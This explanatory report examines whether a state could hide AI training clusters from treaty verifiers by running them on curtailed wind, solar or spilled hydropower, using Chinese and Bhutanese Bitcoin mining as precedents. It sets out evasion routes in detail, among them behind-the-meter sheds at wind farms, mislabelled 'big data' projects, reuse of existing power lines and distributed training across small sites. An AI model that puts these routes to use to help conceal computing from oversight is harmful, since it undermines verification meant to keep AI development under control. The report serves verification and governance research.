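# Powering undeclared AI computing with curtailed wind, solar and surplus hydropower

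## Wasted electricity and the search for undeclared AI clusters

Wind farms, solar plants and hydroelectric dams often deliver less electricity than the weather would allow, because the power lines are full or nobody will buy the rest. Governments publish figures for some of this lost output and count it as waste. Large artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a lot of electricity, so researchers studying how to enforce international limits on AI have proposed monitoring electricity use to detect computing centres that a state keeps secret. A state might try to evade this monitoring by running its secret centre on electricity that official figures already count as wasted. Whether this would work depends on the details of how grids, dams and statistical offices operate. Most of the evidence comes from China, where even the amount of wasted electricity is disputed.

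### Why an agreement would have to find hidden clusters

No treaty limits AI development in this way, but researchers have drafted several that would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the training of more powerful systems until somebody knows how to make them safe. Training is the stage in which a model learns from data, and its size is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This ceiling is low by current standards. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to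 train.

Work on this scale runs on specialised chips, whose computing capacity researchers measure in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100. Under the draft, any set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a facility that inspectors monitor. An undeclared cluster is a large group of chips that a state has not reported, although an agreement obliges it to. Such clusters matter because a violation can be quick. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned size of training run, 1,000 would need 12 days, and 100,000 less than three hours.

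*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's work into two parts: checking that a state's declared computing is what the state claims, and establishing that the state has no other large-scale computing. Inspectors can do much of the checking with access to the declared buildings, where they can count chips and install power meters, but they can learn little there about buildings they don't know exist.

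*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that enforcement is likely to fail first in the search for hidden computing capacity. As better algorithms shrink the amount of computing that a violation needs, the search gets steadily harder, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Keeping monitored chips from misuse and bringing newly made chips under monitoring stay manageable for longer, because inspectors already hold the monitored chips and only a few companies can make new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use chip ownership to set a rough ceiling on what a state could hide. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving something like a million unaccounted for.

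### From chips to megawatts

A megawatt (MW) is a unit for the rate at which electricity flows. A one-megawatt load running for an hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). A million megawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh), the unit countries usually use to report a year's electricity.

An H100 draws 700 watts, but the server around it also needs power for its other processors, memory and fans. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use Nvidia's data sheet for a complete server to estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of about 1 kilowatt. At 130 MW, a cluster running continuously uses 130 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 1.14 TWh a year. The table scales that figure to other cluster sizes and adds the training times from Scher and colleagues.

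| H100s | Power draw | Electricity in a year of continuous running | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 0.001 TWh | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.011 TWh | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 0.11 TWh | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 1.14 TWh | 2.8 hours |

In every row of the table, power multiplied by time comes to about 360 MWh for one run that just reaches the ceiling. The largest cluster in the table uses enough electricity in a year for more than 3,000 such runs. A violator therefore needs very little electricity for one forbidden run at the ceiling, but a large supply year after year for a programme meant to keep pace with the leading laboratories.

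Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chips' computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would match 100,000 H100s on about 51 MW, or 0.45 TWh a year, instead of 130 MW. This is a trend across many chips and may not fit any particular one. A state with access only to less efficient chips would need more electricity than the trend implies. A state with the best chips could also keep drawing 130 MW and get two and a half times the computing.

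### Electricity as a sign

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of the idea. It lists energy monitoring among the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that one state can use without another's permission. The verifier would obtain grid data by espionage or place its own measuring devices, then estimate the computing done at a site from the electricity reaching it. As a precedent, the paper cites economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected exaggeration where the two diverged. It acknowledges that coarse measurements may catch only large violations. It also lists placing the data centre in a power plant, where wasted electricity is available, as a possible way to evade monitoring.

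Scher and colleagues put more weight on what a verifier can see from above. A site that draws as much power as a small city needs large transmission lines, which show up even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and the digging would be visible. Inspectors could then visit every site with an unusually high draw, including aluminium smelters, to check that nobody has converted one into a data centre. They rate power monitoring as very useful for international verification at 10,000 H100-equivalents and above, and give it no role at 1,000 or below. Their reasoning depends on the electricity having to travel to the chips. But a large dam or wind farm already has a substation and heavy lines to carry power out, so a cluster beside it might need no new line visible to satellites.

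Scher and Thiergart doubt that a search for buildings can succeed against a determined state. Distributed training, in which separate sites work together on one model, would let a violator split 100,000 H100s into 20 clusters of 5,000. Each cluster would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which Scher and Thiergart consider too small to be a useful sign. Even if the split raised the cost of a training run by 30%, their illustrative figure, a state could afford it. They would rather track the chips from the factory onwards.

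Researchers also disagree about whether a verifier could get the data. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data generally less sensitive than other intelligence, and so easier to share. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, agree that even coarse information about power use could expose undeclared data centres, but point out that the layout of a grid is itself strategically valuable. They sketch a secure way to compare the state's account of its grid with the verifier's own estimates, but note that each side might learn more from the result than the other intended. Much depends on the level of detail. Many governments publish national totals every year, but a verifier looking for a cluster would want a map of every large load, which would also be useful to anyone planning an attack.

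Koopmanschap and Barten are the most pessimistic about detecting AI clusters from power data in practice. They would look for a high, flat load that hardly changes between day and night. At 10,000 H100-equivalents the load is visible to the utility, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines look much the same, and the United States alone has 137 known mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Reading the utility's records also requires its cooperation, whereas Wasil and colleagues describe the method as needing no permission. The method fails for a cluster of any size that generates its electricity off the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten still see some value in power data as a complement to satellite images, which they trust down to about 10 MW, because an ordinary-looking building may draw an unusual amount of power. A cluster that ran only when the wind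 blew would also lack the flat load they would look for.

### Curtailed, spilled, stranded and unrecorded electricity

Discussions of "wasted" power run together several things that a verifier has to keep apart.

Curtailment is wind or solar output that a plant could have produced but did not deliver because of grid or market conditions. Suppose a wind farm has enough wind to produce 80 MW for four hours, but the grid's control room orders it to hold at 30 MW. Its potential output, meaning what it would have produced in that weather without any restrictions, is 320 MWh. It delivers 120 MWh and curtails 200 MWh, so its curtailment rate for those hours is 62.5%. Because the turbines never generated the 200 MWh, no meter records it, and the farm can only estimate it from the wind.

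At a dam, the equivalent of curtailment is spill, which is water that bypasses the turbines although it could have generated electricity. Suppose rain and snowmelt fill a reservoir, and three of the dam's four turbines produce all the power that buyers will take. The operator then releases the remaining water through the gates. Water released while all four turbines are at full power does not count as spill, since no turbine could have used it.

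Stranded power is generation that cannot reach buyers because transmission lines or nearby demand are lacking. The term describes a cause of waste. If a hydropower turbine stands idle because the only transmission line out of the valley is full, its power is stranded. If the line has room but the operator cuts generation because the price has collapsed, the dam still spills water, but the lost power is not stranded.

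Unrecorded electricity may not be wasted. For example, a workshop might run its machines on rooftop solar panels in a country whose national survey leaves out installations that small. The workshop uses the output behind the meter (on its own side of the meter that records deliveries to the public grid), so the output appears in no official table. None of it is surplus, because the machines use all of it and the workshop would otherwise buy the same amount from the grid.

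Surplus electricity can therefore be fully recorded, like the wind farm's 200 MWh if the farm enters them in its curtailment return, and unrecorded electricity need not be surplus, as the output of the roof shows. A violator would benefit from surplus that can be used without leaving a record. For example, a shed of AI chips could sit on the wind farm's side of the grid meter. When the control room ordered the farm down to 30 MW, the turbines would keep producing 80 MW and the chips would use the other 50 MW, enough for about 38,000 H100s. The grid meter would still read 30 MW. If the farm still reported 200 MWh of curtailment, the official figures would include electricity used to train a model as wasted. If it reported honestly, its curtailment would drop to zero, which might prompt questions.

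### The argument in four premises

The case that a state could power an undeclared cluster in this way rests on four claims.

1. **The surplus is large enough.** A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 1.14 TWh for a year of continuous running. A national total above that amount is only a start, because the cluster also needs many megawatts in one place, or in a few places that it can link.
2. **AI computing can use it.** Surplus comes on windy nights, at sunny middays and in wet months. The share of the year in which a supply is available is its duty factor, and 130 MW with a duty factor of 30% yields only 0.34 TWh. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and they would stand idle for the rest of the year unless the state found other power for them.
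3. **The use escapes the record.** The electricity that the chips consume must not appear in the grid operator's accounts or in national statistics on generation and consumption, whether because those sources have gaps or because the state falsifies them.
4. **Its absence from the waste figures goes unnoticed.** Electricity that a cluster uses is no longer wasted. Either the published figures go on counting it as waste, or they fall and no outsider draws the right conclusion. The size of the surplus matters here a second time, since 1.14 TWh is easier to lose in a large total that swings from year to year than in a small and steady one.

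All four claims must be true of the same electricity, so spilled water in one province and uncounted rooftop solar in another do not together make a hidden power supply.

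## Bitcoin mining on surplus hydropower in Sichuan and Bhutan

Bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for large-scale computing on electricity that a grid cannot absorb. Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Computers around the world compete to add the next batch of transactions to its public ledger by making enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. Miners, who run these computers, use specialised chips that can do almost nothing else, so a mine could not train an AI model. As a user of electricity, though, a mine is much like an AI cluster, since both draw megawatts and need little from their location besides power, cooling and an internet connection.

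Electricity typically makes up 60–70% of a Bitcoin mine's expenses, according to ChinaFile's *Inside the World of Chinese Bitcoin ‘Mining’*. Miners therefore look for the cheapest electricity, and in the 2010s many found it beside the dams of southwest China. Bhutan later built its own mines without telling the public.

### Why Sichuan's dams spill water

Sichuan lies where several large rivers drop from the Tibetan Plateau, and it produces more hydropower than any other Chinese province. Jiang Zhuoer, founder of the mining service BTC.TOP, said in the South China Morning Post's *Sichuan takes lenient stance on bitcoin mining amid national crackdown* that generation triples when the rivers swell each summer, while air conditioning raises electricity use by only 30%.

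A large reservoir can store some of the summer's water for the winter, but many smaller dams have almost no storage and must run water through their turbines or spill it on the day it arrives. The electricity needs a buyer, and much of it has to be sent elsewhere. The South China Morning Post reported that Sichuan exported 104 TWh to other regions in a single year, or 30% of the province's output. The rainy season starts in May and lasts four to five months. When the transmission lines out of the province are full during those months and local demand is met, the dams spill the excess water.

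The Guizhou Energy Bureau's *前三季度重点地区及主要河流（河段）水电利用统计表* is a table of hydropower use by province and river for the first three quarters of a year, apparently 2017. Its data come from the grid companies, the China Electricity Council (an industry association) and the national renewable energy information centre. Some of its rows are below, converted to terawatt-hours.

| Province or river | Delivered to the grid (TWh) | Spill (TWh) | Official utilisation rate |
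|---|---|---|---|
| Yunnan province | 165.5 | 24.1 | 87.3% |
| Sichuan province | 233.4 | 12.4 | 88% |
| Dadu river | 31.5 | 16.0 | 66.3% |
| Middle Jinsha river | 32.5 | 14.3 | 69.5% |
| Yalong river | 55.4 | 4.3 | 92.8% |
| Lower Jinsha river | 70.8 | 4.1 | 94.5% |

The table's figure for Sichuan, 12.4 TWh, covers only "peak-shaving" spill, according to a note under the table. This is water that dams release when they cut their output in hours of low demand, mostly at night. The provincial figure is therefore lower than the 16.0 TWh spilled on the Dadu alone, whose dams are in Sichuan.

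Sichuan's utilisation rate seems to include spill that the province's stated figure leaves out. In Yunnan's row, dividing delivered electricity by the sum of delivered electricity and spill gives the published rate of 87.3%. The same calculation for Sichuan gives 95%, but the published rate is 88%. If the published rate is right, Sichuan spilled about 32 TWh, more than two and a half times the stated amount. The stated figure would then omit some 19 TWh of surplus, enough to run 1.7 million H100s for a year.

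Reported losses in Ganzi (also spelled Garze), a mountainous prefecture in western Sichuan, also make a provincial loss of 32 TWh more plausible than one of 12 TWh. The prefecture government said its hydropower plants generated 41.5 TWh in 2017, according to CoinDesk (2020), a cryptocurrency news site. The copy of the article on cryptonewz (2020) also gives the excess, 16.3 TWh. This was presumably on top of the 41.5 TWh, because water that bypasses the turbines generates nothing. In that case, Ganzi lost 28% of what its plants could have produced. If the prefecture counted the excess as part of the 41.5 TWh, the share was 39%. The excess figure is secondhand and its definition is unclear.

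China generated 1,194.5 TWh of hydropower in 2017, according to the Chinese government's *2017年度全国可再生能源电力发展监测评价报告* (2018). Yunnan's 24 TWh and the 32 TWh implied for Sichuan together equal almost 5% of that total. Spread evenly over four months, Ganzi's 16.3 TWh would have averaged about 5,600 MW, enough to run more than 40 clusters of 100,000 H100s each. No single site had nearly this much surplus power, because the prefecture's dams are spread along several river valleys.

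### How the miners bought their power

When a small dam has no storage and its power line is full, its owner earns nothing from the water it spills, and so gains from selling power at any price that covers the cost of running the turbines. A miner who puts a shed next to the powerhouse can pay such a price and needs no transmission line. ChinaFile shows one such mine in September 2016, beside a hydroelectric plant in Aba, another mountain prefecture in Sichuan.

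The cheap surplus hydropower was available only in the wet season. A supply that is available for five months a year has a duty factor of about 42%, but mining machines lose value all year. Many miners therefore ran their machines in Sichuan in the wet months and trucked them to Xinjiang or Inner Mongolia for the dry ones. Caixin Global (2021) notes that mines in those two regions ran chiefly on coal.

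A good part of this electricity was recorded, although accounts of the period often describe it as if it were not. In July 2019 the Sichuan government decided to set up demonstration zones where energy-intensive industries would use summer and autumn hydropower that would otherwise go to waste. It chose six remote areas, according to the South China Morning Post. Companies in the zones had the province's approval, and the government wanted their consumption recorded as a success in reducing this waste.

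Colin Wu, a blogger who follows the industry, reported that five supposed "big data" projects in Liangshan, one of the six areas, were actually mines. All of their electricity could be recorded even though the projects were mislabelled on the approved list. A verifier should probably worry about this at least as much as about missing meter readings. A state could describe an AI cluster as a cloud-storage centre and sell it surplus power under a published scheme, and its electricity statistics would still be correct.

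Other mines bought electricity directly from power stations, bypassing State Grid, the company that runs most of China's network. These sales most closely resemble a behind-the-meter cluster, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether water had generated power for a mine or gone over the spillway.

Officials knew about the practice, however. According to an April 2020 notice quoted by CoinDesk, blockchain companies on such private supplies "should be rectified in due time". The wording was mild, as was national policy at the time. In April 2019, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, had put bitcoin mining on a draft list of industries to eliminate, but it dropped mining from the final list that November.

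### The closures of 2021

The tolerance ended in 2021. The authorities first closed mines in coal-dependent regions such as Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia. Caixin Global reports that many in the industry expected Sichuan to be spared because its mines ran on hydropower and did not raise carbon emissions. In June, Barrett (2021) reported in *China is rationing hydropower—and Bitcoin mines are getting cut off* that the NDRC had sent Sichuan's power companies a memo ordering them to "filter out" and clean up the mines. Such an order is useful only if the companies can tell which customers are miners, which suggests that many of the mines were ordinary metered customers.

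In Yunnan, Sichuan's neighbour to the south, the energy authority announced that by the end of September it had found 246 small and midsize hydropower stations supplying miners directly and had told them to stop. Forkast put the expected saving at about 2 billion kilowatt-hours (2 TWh).

That is enough electricity to run about 175,000 H100s for a year, but it was spread thinly, averaging about 8,100 MWh per station. A mine using that amount over the whole year would draw 0.9 MW, and one using it within four wet months would draw 2.8 MW, enough for roughly 2,100 H100s. A state that wanted 100,000 H100s on stations like these would need to build at nearly 50 of them, connect the sites well enough to work on one model, and find other power for the dry season. It would do better to use a few of the region's many large dams.

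Smaller sites are also harder for an outsider to find. A 2.8 MW mine is well below the size of about 10 MW down to which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite images reliable. The unauthorised sales totalled only 2 TWh, about a twelfth of the energy that Yunnan's dams had spilled in the first nine months of 2017.

Yunnan's success is weak evidence that a foreign verifier could find hidden computing. A provincial energy authority can inspect any power station, examine its accounts and threaten its licence. The miners, so far as they hid at all, were hiding from the grid company and local officials to pay less for power, and had no reason to plan against foreign intelligence services. In the situation that a verifier fears, the authorities that searched in 2021 would be helping to conceal the load.

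The miners had no state backing, yet more than 200 power stations in one province sold them electricity outside the rules until the government made a determined effort to stop it. Small private companies can put computers at a dam and run them on power that never reaches the grid, so a government would find this part of powering undeclared AI computing easy.

### Mining after the ban

The ban did not last in practice. Morris (2022) was already writing about mining in China the May after the ban, although the government had labelled the industry "extremely harmful". By late 2025 China had climbed back to third place with 14% of global mining, according to Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025), which draws on Reuters and Hashrate Index data. CryptoQuant, another data provider, puts the share at 15 to 20% (cryptonewz, 2025).

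Bitcoin mining in China still uses a lot of electricity, although it is banned. Coinspeaker's *China’s Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban* puts the American share at 37.75%, or 389.3 exahashes (quintillions of guesses) per second. China's 14% would then be about 144 exahashes per second. If the mining machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, an assumed figure in line with recent models, they draw about 2,900 MW, as much as 22 clusters of 100,000 H100s.

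The estimate is uncertain because it relies on miners' internet addresses, which anyone can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). But sales of mining machines provide separate evidence. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 30.3% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from 2.8% in 2022. Coinspeaker cites a source with direct knowledge of the figures who put the share above 50% in the second quarter of 2025.

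Neither the mining network data nor the hardware sales records came from electricity data. Bitcoin miners have to take part in a public network to earn anything, so outsiders can detect activity even from illegal mines. Similar network data would not be available for AI, because a cluster can train a model without any outside communication. Sales records would be as useful for AI chips as for mining machines, which supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips from the factory.

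The revival again relies on surplus power, though partly in a different region. Most of the new mining is in Xinjiang, which can generate more cheap electricity than its lines can carry to other provinces. According to cryptonewz, miners told Reuters that excess power in both Xinjiang and Sichuan was encouraging new underground projects.

It is uncertain how much surplus hydropower Sichuan still has in a typical year. The 2017 figures date from a period of unusually heavy spill, and new long-distance lines to east coast cities have opened since. The surplus also varies with the weather and with demand. Barrett described hydropower rationing in June 2021, which should have been in the wet season. In August 2022, a severe drought left Sichuan so short of electricity that the province ordered factories to close. A cluster that depended on spill would have had no power that month unless the state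 gave it electricity that homes and factories also needed.

### Bhutan's undisclosed mines

Private miners in China used surplus power, at times against the state's wishes. In Bhutan, a country of about 750,000 people, the state itself mined bitcoin and kept quiet about it. It did so through Druk Holding and Investments (DHI), the company that manages the government's commercial assets.

The best official account is in the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Bhutan 2024 Article IV Consultation* (2024), a regular review of the country's economy. According to the IMF, mining at DHI's 420 MW facility began in 2022. Bhutan's central bank had financed it by buying $539 million of securities from DHI between August 2020 and April 2022, which used about 40% of the country's foreign reserves. DHI did not publicly disclose the investment until April 2023. Running continuously at full power, the facility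 would use 3.7 TWh a year, as much as about 320,000 H100s.

Sources disagree about when mining in Bhutan began. The World's *A tiny Himalayan nation's big crypto gamble* (2025) puts the start as early as 2018, while Brookings dates DHI's first investment in mining hardware to 2019. Small trials may have come years before the large facility that the IMF describes. ThePrint cites a Bhutanese policy from January 2019 that was meant to test whether the country's cheap electricity and cool climate could make mining profitable. If ThePrint is right, the published policy was a clue that outsiders could have followed up.

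In November 2023, Forbes located four Bitcoin mines that Bhutan's government had never made public. Its journalists combined images from Planet Labs, Satellite Vu and Google Earth with information from people who knew about Bhutan's investments, according to Business Insider's *Remote mountain Kingdom of Bhutan is operating secret, state-owned Bitcoin mining facilities* (2023). The images showed long rectangular mining units and cooling equipment among dense forests and mountains.

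Commercial satellite images succeeded here in difficult terrain, but the case is weaker evidence that images alone can reveal a hidden programme. The journalists were searching a small country for mines they knew existed, they had human sources, and DHI had admitted to mining about seven months before the article appeared.

A state can also avoid conspicuous construction by reusing existing infrastructure. The largest mine stood on the grounds of Education City, a failed $1 billion development that already had roads, a water supply and power lines, ThePrint reports. Scher and colleagues expect new transmission lines to reveal a large hidden load, but the lines at Education City had already been built for the development.

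Estimating how much computing was at the sites proved harder than finding them. According to ForkLog's account of the Forbes investigation, the images suggested a capacity of about 100 MW for a separate mine at Gedu, which matches the IMF's figure. That mine belonged to Bitdeer, a Singapore-based company whose partnership with the government Druk Holding & Investments (2023) had announced openly. But the journalists also thought that the state's own mines might be less powerful than Bitdeer's. This fits the IMF's figure of 420 MW for the state's mines if they meant the 600 MW that Bitdeer planned, but if they meant the 100 MW already standing at Gedu, they underestimated the state's capacity by a factor of more than four.

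### What the mines left in Bhutan's accounts

The mines had a large effect on Bhutan's economic statistics. The World Bank's *Bhutan Development Update* (2024) reports that imports of computer equipment for mining equalled 6% of gross domestic product (GDP) in 2022. These imports helped push the country's current account deficit, roughly how much more it pays the rest of the world than it receives, to 34.3% of GDP in fiscal year 2022/23.

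Official figures concealed part of this for a while. Bhutan reported foreign reserves of $1.437 billion for December 2021, but later cut the figure by about a third, to $970 million, to account for the loan to DHI. As late as 2024, the IMF warned that Bhutan's GDP statistics did not reflect the full impact of mining because the data were not available. International institutions with regular access to officials had worked with incomplete numbers for more than a year, without anyone needing to alter the electricity statistics.

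The mining also left a trace in Bhutan's electricity exports. Hydropower is Bhutan's largest export, and nearly all of it goes to India. The World Bank found that hydropower exports to India fell by 13.2% in 2022/23 and linked the decline to higher consumption at home, including mining. The IMF also lists lower electricity exports among the costs of the mines. India could see the fall in its own import figures without help from Bhutan. But the fall alone would have been weak evidence of mining, because a dry year or a new factory could have had the same effect.

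The fall in exports also casts doubt on whether the mines ran on "surplus" hydropower, as journalists and Bhutanese officials say. Bhutan has more electricity than it needs in summer, when the snow melts, and too little in winter, but it can normally sell the summer surplus to India. According to the IMF, the agreements that paid for many of the dams commit India to buy all their surplus electricity at a price that covers the cost plus a profit margin. Bhutan could therefore probably have sold most of the power that went to the mines. The mines competed with exports, whereas a mine at a Sichuan dam that would otherwise have spilled its water would have taken no power from any customer.

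Bhutan's small size mattered just as much in making the mining visible. A load of 420 MW was large compared with the country's total hydropower capacity, and the machines cost a fifth of a year's GDP. Going by the export figures above, the same load running all year would use about 1% of Sichuan's electricity output, and buying the machines would not visibly affect China's trade balance. An analyst looking for the falling exports and shrinking reserves seen in Bhutan would find neither in China.

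Outsiders could also consult Bitcoin's public ledger, but they still disagree about what it shows. Brookings describes large monthly deposits of bitcoin continuing at the end of 2025. Bitcoinist's *Bhutan Transfers $8 Million In Bitcoin Amid Ongoing Bitcoin Liquidation* (2026) counts more than 12 months without a deposit above $100,000 and questions whether Bhutan is mining at all. The IMF (2026) observes only that imports for mining have fallen, which would be true whether the mines had closed or were running on their existing machines. Three years after the disclosure, outsiders cannot say with confidence whether hundreds of megawatts of computing in a small and fairly open country are switched on.

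### Bhutan's plans for AI

Bhutan now wants to attract AI data centres, and it plans to run them on firm power, which the supplier guarantees at all times, rather than on surplus hydropower. In June 2026 the authority in charge of Gelephu Mindfulness City, a new economic zone on the Indian border, signed a letter of intent with SATO Technology, a small Canadian company that mines bitcoin in Québec. Bhutan News Network's *GMC collaborates with Canadian tech corp* (2026) reports that the agreement reserves 100 MW of firm power for an AI campus that would start at 5 MW. The deal still depends on financing and binding contracts.

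DHI has proposed an AI data centre of its own. The Bhutanese's *DHI proposes AI Data Center powered entirely by renewable energy* lists power shortages in the dry winter months among the project's main risks. A winter shutdown is an inconvenience for miners, but AI work generally tolerates interruption less well. Business Bhutan's *Bhutan’s Digital Assets* presents miners' ability to stop as an advantage over conventional data centres.

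Losing power would idle more capital at an AI cluster than at a Bitcoin mine, because AI hardware costs more per megawatt. If DHI's $539 million paid for the whole 420 MW facility, mining cost Bhutan about $1.3 million per megawatt. DHI expects its AI data centre to cost $10 million per megawatt. At the prices Scher and colleagues give, the chips alone for an H100 cluster would cost about $23 million per megawatt, so each month without power would idle about 18 times as much capital per megawatt as at the mines.

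## Whether AI computing can run on intermittent power

China wastes far more electricity than a hidden cluster would use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s drawing 130 MW continuously for six months would use about 0.57 TWh. One disputed estimate puts China's wind and solar curtailment in the first half of 2026 at 360 TWh, and the cluster would need about 0.16% of that. If the true figure were a tenth of the estimate, the cluster would still need less than 2% of the curtailed power.

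A cluster can use only the surplus power available at its own site at any given moment. The resulting interruptions are a serious obstacle to a longer programme, but they hardly matter for a single forbidden training run. With 100,000 H100s, a state could reach the ceiling in the draft treaty in one windy night. With 1,000 H100s and power for a quarter of the time, it could finish in about seven weeks, compared with 12 days on continuous power.

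### Fewer hours, more chips

If power is available for only a share *d* of the year (the duty factor), a cluster needs 1/*d* times as many chips to do the same computing as one that runs all year. At *d* = 0.25, the state needs 400,000 H100s to match 100,000 running continuously. Both clusters use 1.14 TWh a year, but the larger one uses it in a quarter of the time, so it draws 520 MW while running instead of 130 MW. At a dam with surplus water for five months of the year, *d* is 5/12, and the state needs about 240,000 H100s drawing 312 MW.

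These are minimum figures because they assume that the work stops and restarts without loss and that, whenever there is surplus power, it covers the whole load.

At 2025 prices the extra 300,000 chips in the first example would cost about $9 billion. The 1.14 TWh of electricity they save would cost only $68 million at $60 per MWh, the American price used in *Extreme Scaling of Supercomputing with Stranded Power* (Yang and Chien, 2016). If an owner writes off 100,000 H100s over five years, the chips cost about $68,000 an hour whether they run or not, and the power to run them costs less than $8,000 an hour. The owner would therefore not idle them to save on electricity. According to AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026), Pei Shanpeng, a director at the Chinese power company State Power Investment Corp, said that operators of commercial data centres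 have paid so much for their chips that they want to use them as intensively as possible, and can hardly adjust their load.

A state trying to hide a cluster might accept the expense, but it would also have to get the chips. Another 300,000 would be almost a third of the roughly one million that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain untraced worldwide. If the state can't get more chips, a low duty factor shrinks its programme. At *d* = 0.25, 100,000 hidden H100s do the work of 25,000 running continuously.

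### How often a wind farm has power to spare

The most detailed measurements come from Andrew Chien's group at the University of Chicago. Chien, Yang and Zhang (2017), in *Characterizing Curtailed and Uneconomic Renewable Power in the Mid-continent Independent System Operator*, analysed 40 months of market records from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest. For each five-minute interval, the records give the power each wind farm offered, the power the grid took, and the price.

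University of Chicago's *Breaking through to a greener cloud using stranded power* reports that the surplus at seven MISO sites could have run as much computing as the world's 250 largest supercomputers combined. 99% of the time, at least one wind farm in the grid had surplus power, but any single farm had it much less often. The duty factor (the share of time a site could power the computers) fell as the load grew, because a site can spare 32 MW less often than 4 MW.

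The first two columns of the table give Chien and colleagues' results for the sites with the most surplus power. The other two scale those results up to a programme that averages 130 MW over the year.

| Load at each site | Duty factor | Sites needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 MW | 45% | 73 | 222,000 |
| 8 MW | 40% | 41 | 250,000 |
| 16 MW | 35% | 24 | 286,000 |
| 32 MW | 30% | 14 | 333,000 |

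A state that spreads its chips over many small sites gets more use out of each chip, but has to build in dozens of places. The table shows a favorable case for the violator, since few wind farms in the study were as good as these. The surplus peaked in spring and autumn and late at night, and shrank in summer, when regional demand is highest.

The definition of surplus in these studies makes them look more favourable to a hidden cluster than they are. The Chicago group counts power as stranded if the grid refused it or if the wind farm delivered it at a zero or negative price. At the site with the most surplus, only about a tenth of that energy was curtailed, and a cluster could have used that tenth without changing the site's recorded deliveries. The wind farm sent the rest through its meter to the grid, so diverting it to a cluster would have reduced those recorded deliveries.

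The American duty factors do not apply directly to China, where curtailment has different causes and much of it is solar. A solar plant with surplus power for six hours around noon every day would give a duty factor of 25%, with no power at night.

### Supercomputers in containers

Chien's group also designed the Zero-Carbon Cloud (ZCCloud), a computing system that uses this power. Its servers sit in shipping containers at wind farms and shut down whenever the surplus ends. An ordinary supercomputer on grid power shares their workload and keeps running while they are off.

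Yang and Chien simulated the design with a year of real jobs from Mira, a 4 MW supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. When power was available 80% of the time, adding containers gave 20 to 34% more work per dollar than enlarging the ordinary machine. In simulations with a regular daily on-off cycle, containers that had power for half the time or less did worse than the ordinary machine.

The favourable result depends on several assumptions. The 80% duty factor comes from counting power as surplus if its average price over a period stays below $5 per MWh. Counting only the five-minute intervals with a negative price reduces the duty factor to 21%. The jobs were also short, averaging 1.7 hours, and the simulated scheduler had information no real operator has, because it knew in advance how long each period of power would last.

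Free electricity accounts for only about a tenth of the savings in the basic scenario. Most of the rest comes from housing the servers in containers, which can be placed anywhere, instead of a purpose-built data centre. In *Large-scale and Extreme-scale Computing with Stranded Green Power*, Yang and Chien (2017) find the approach more attractive in countries with expensive electricity, such as Japan.

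Running computers on intermittent power is harder to justify when the hardware is more expensive. In the 2016 study, the advantage disappeared when computers cost one and a half times the assumed price of about $24 million per megawatt. The chips alone in an H100 cluster cost about that much, before servers, cabling and buildings. A company choosing where to put AI chips today would have less reason to build a ZCCloud than a supercomputing centre had in 2016. A state that wants secrecy may build one anyway, and the simulations suggest it would do useful work.

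### Which AI work can stop

AI workloads differ in how well they cope with a power cut.

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Operators regularly save the state of the model, so a sudden stop loses only the work done since the last save, plus the time needed to restart. A few minutes' warning reduces the loss. Yang and Chien include a 1 MWh battery for each 4 MW of computing, enough to run it at full load for 15 minutes so that it can save its work before shutting down. At the same ratio, 130 MW of computing would need about 33 MWh of batteries.

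Inference, the running of a finished model, is harder to interrupt when people are waiting for answers. To keep serving its customers when the wind drops, a chatbot provider would have to move the traffic to another site with idle chips and power.

Batch work tolerates interruption best. It consists of many separate tasks without an urgent deadline, such as testing a model on thousands of problems or using it to write training data for the next model. Any site can run any task, and a site that stops loses only its unfinished tasks. A hidden cluster would probably have no public customers, so much of its inference could run as batch work.

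*Distributed LLM Pretraining During Renewable Curtailment Windows* (Wiesner, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for training, the difficult case. It used three sites with four Nvidia A100 chips each, matched with grid data from California, Texas and South Australia in January 2026. A site could run only when its region appeared to have surplus renewable power. If only one site had power, it trained alone. If several did, each trained its own copy of the model, and a coordinator averaged the copies every ten minutes. Training paused when no site had power.

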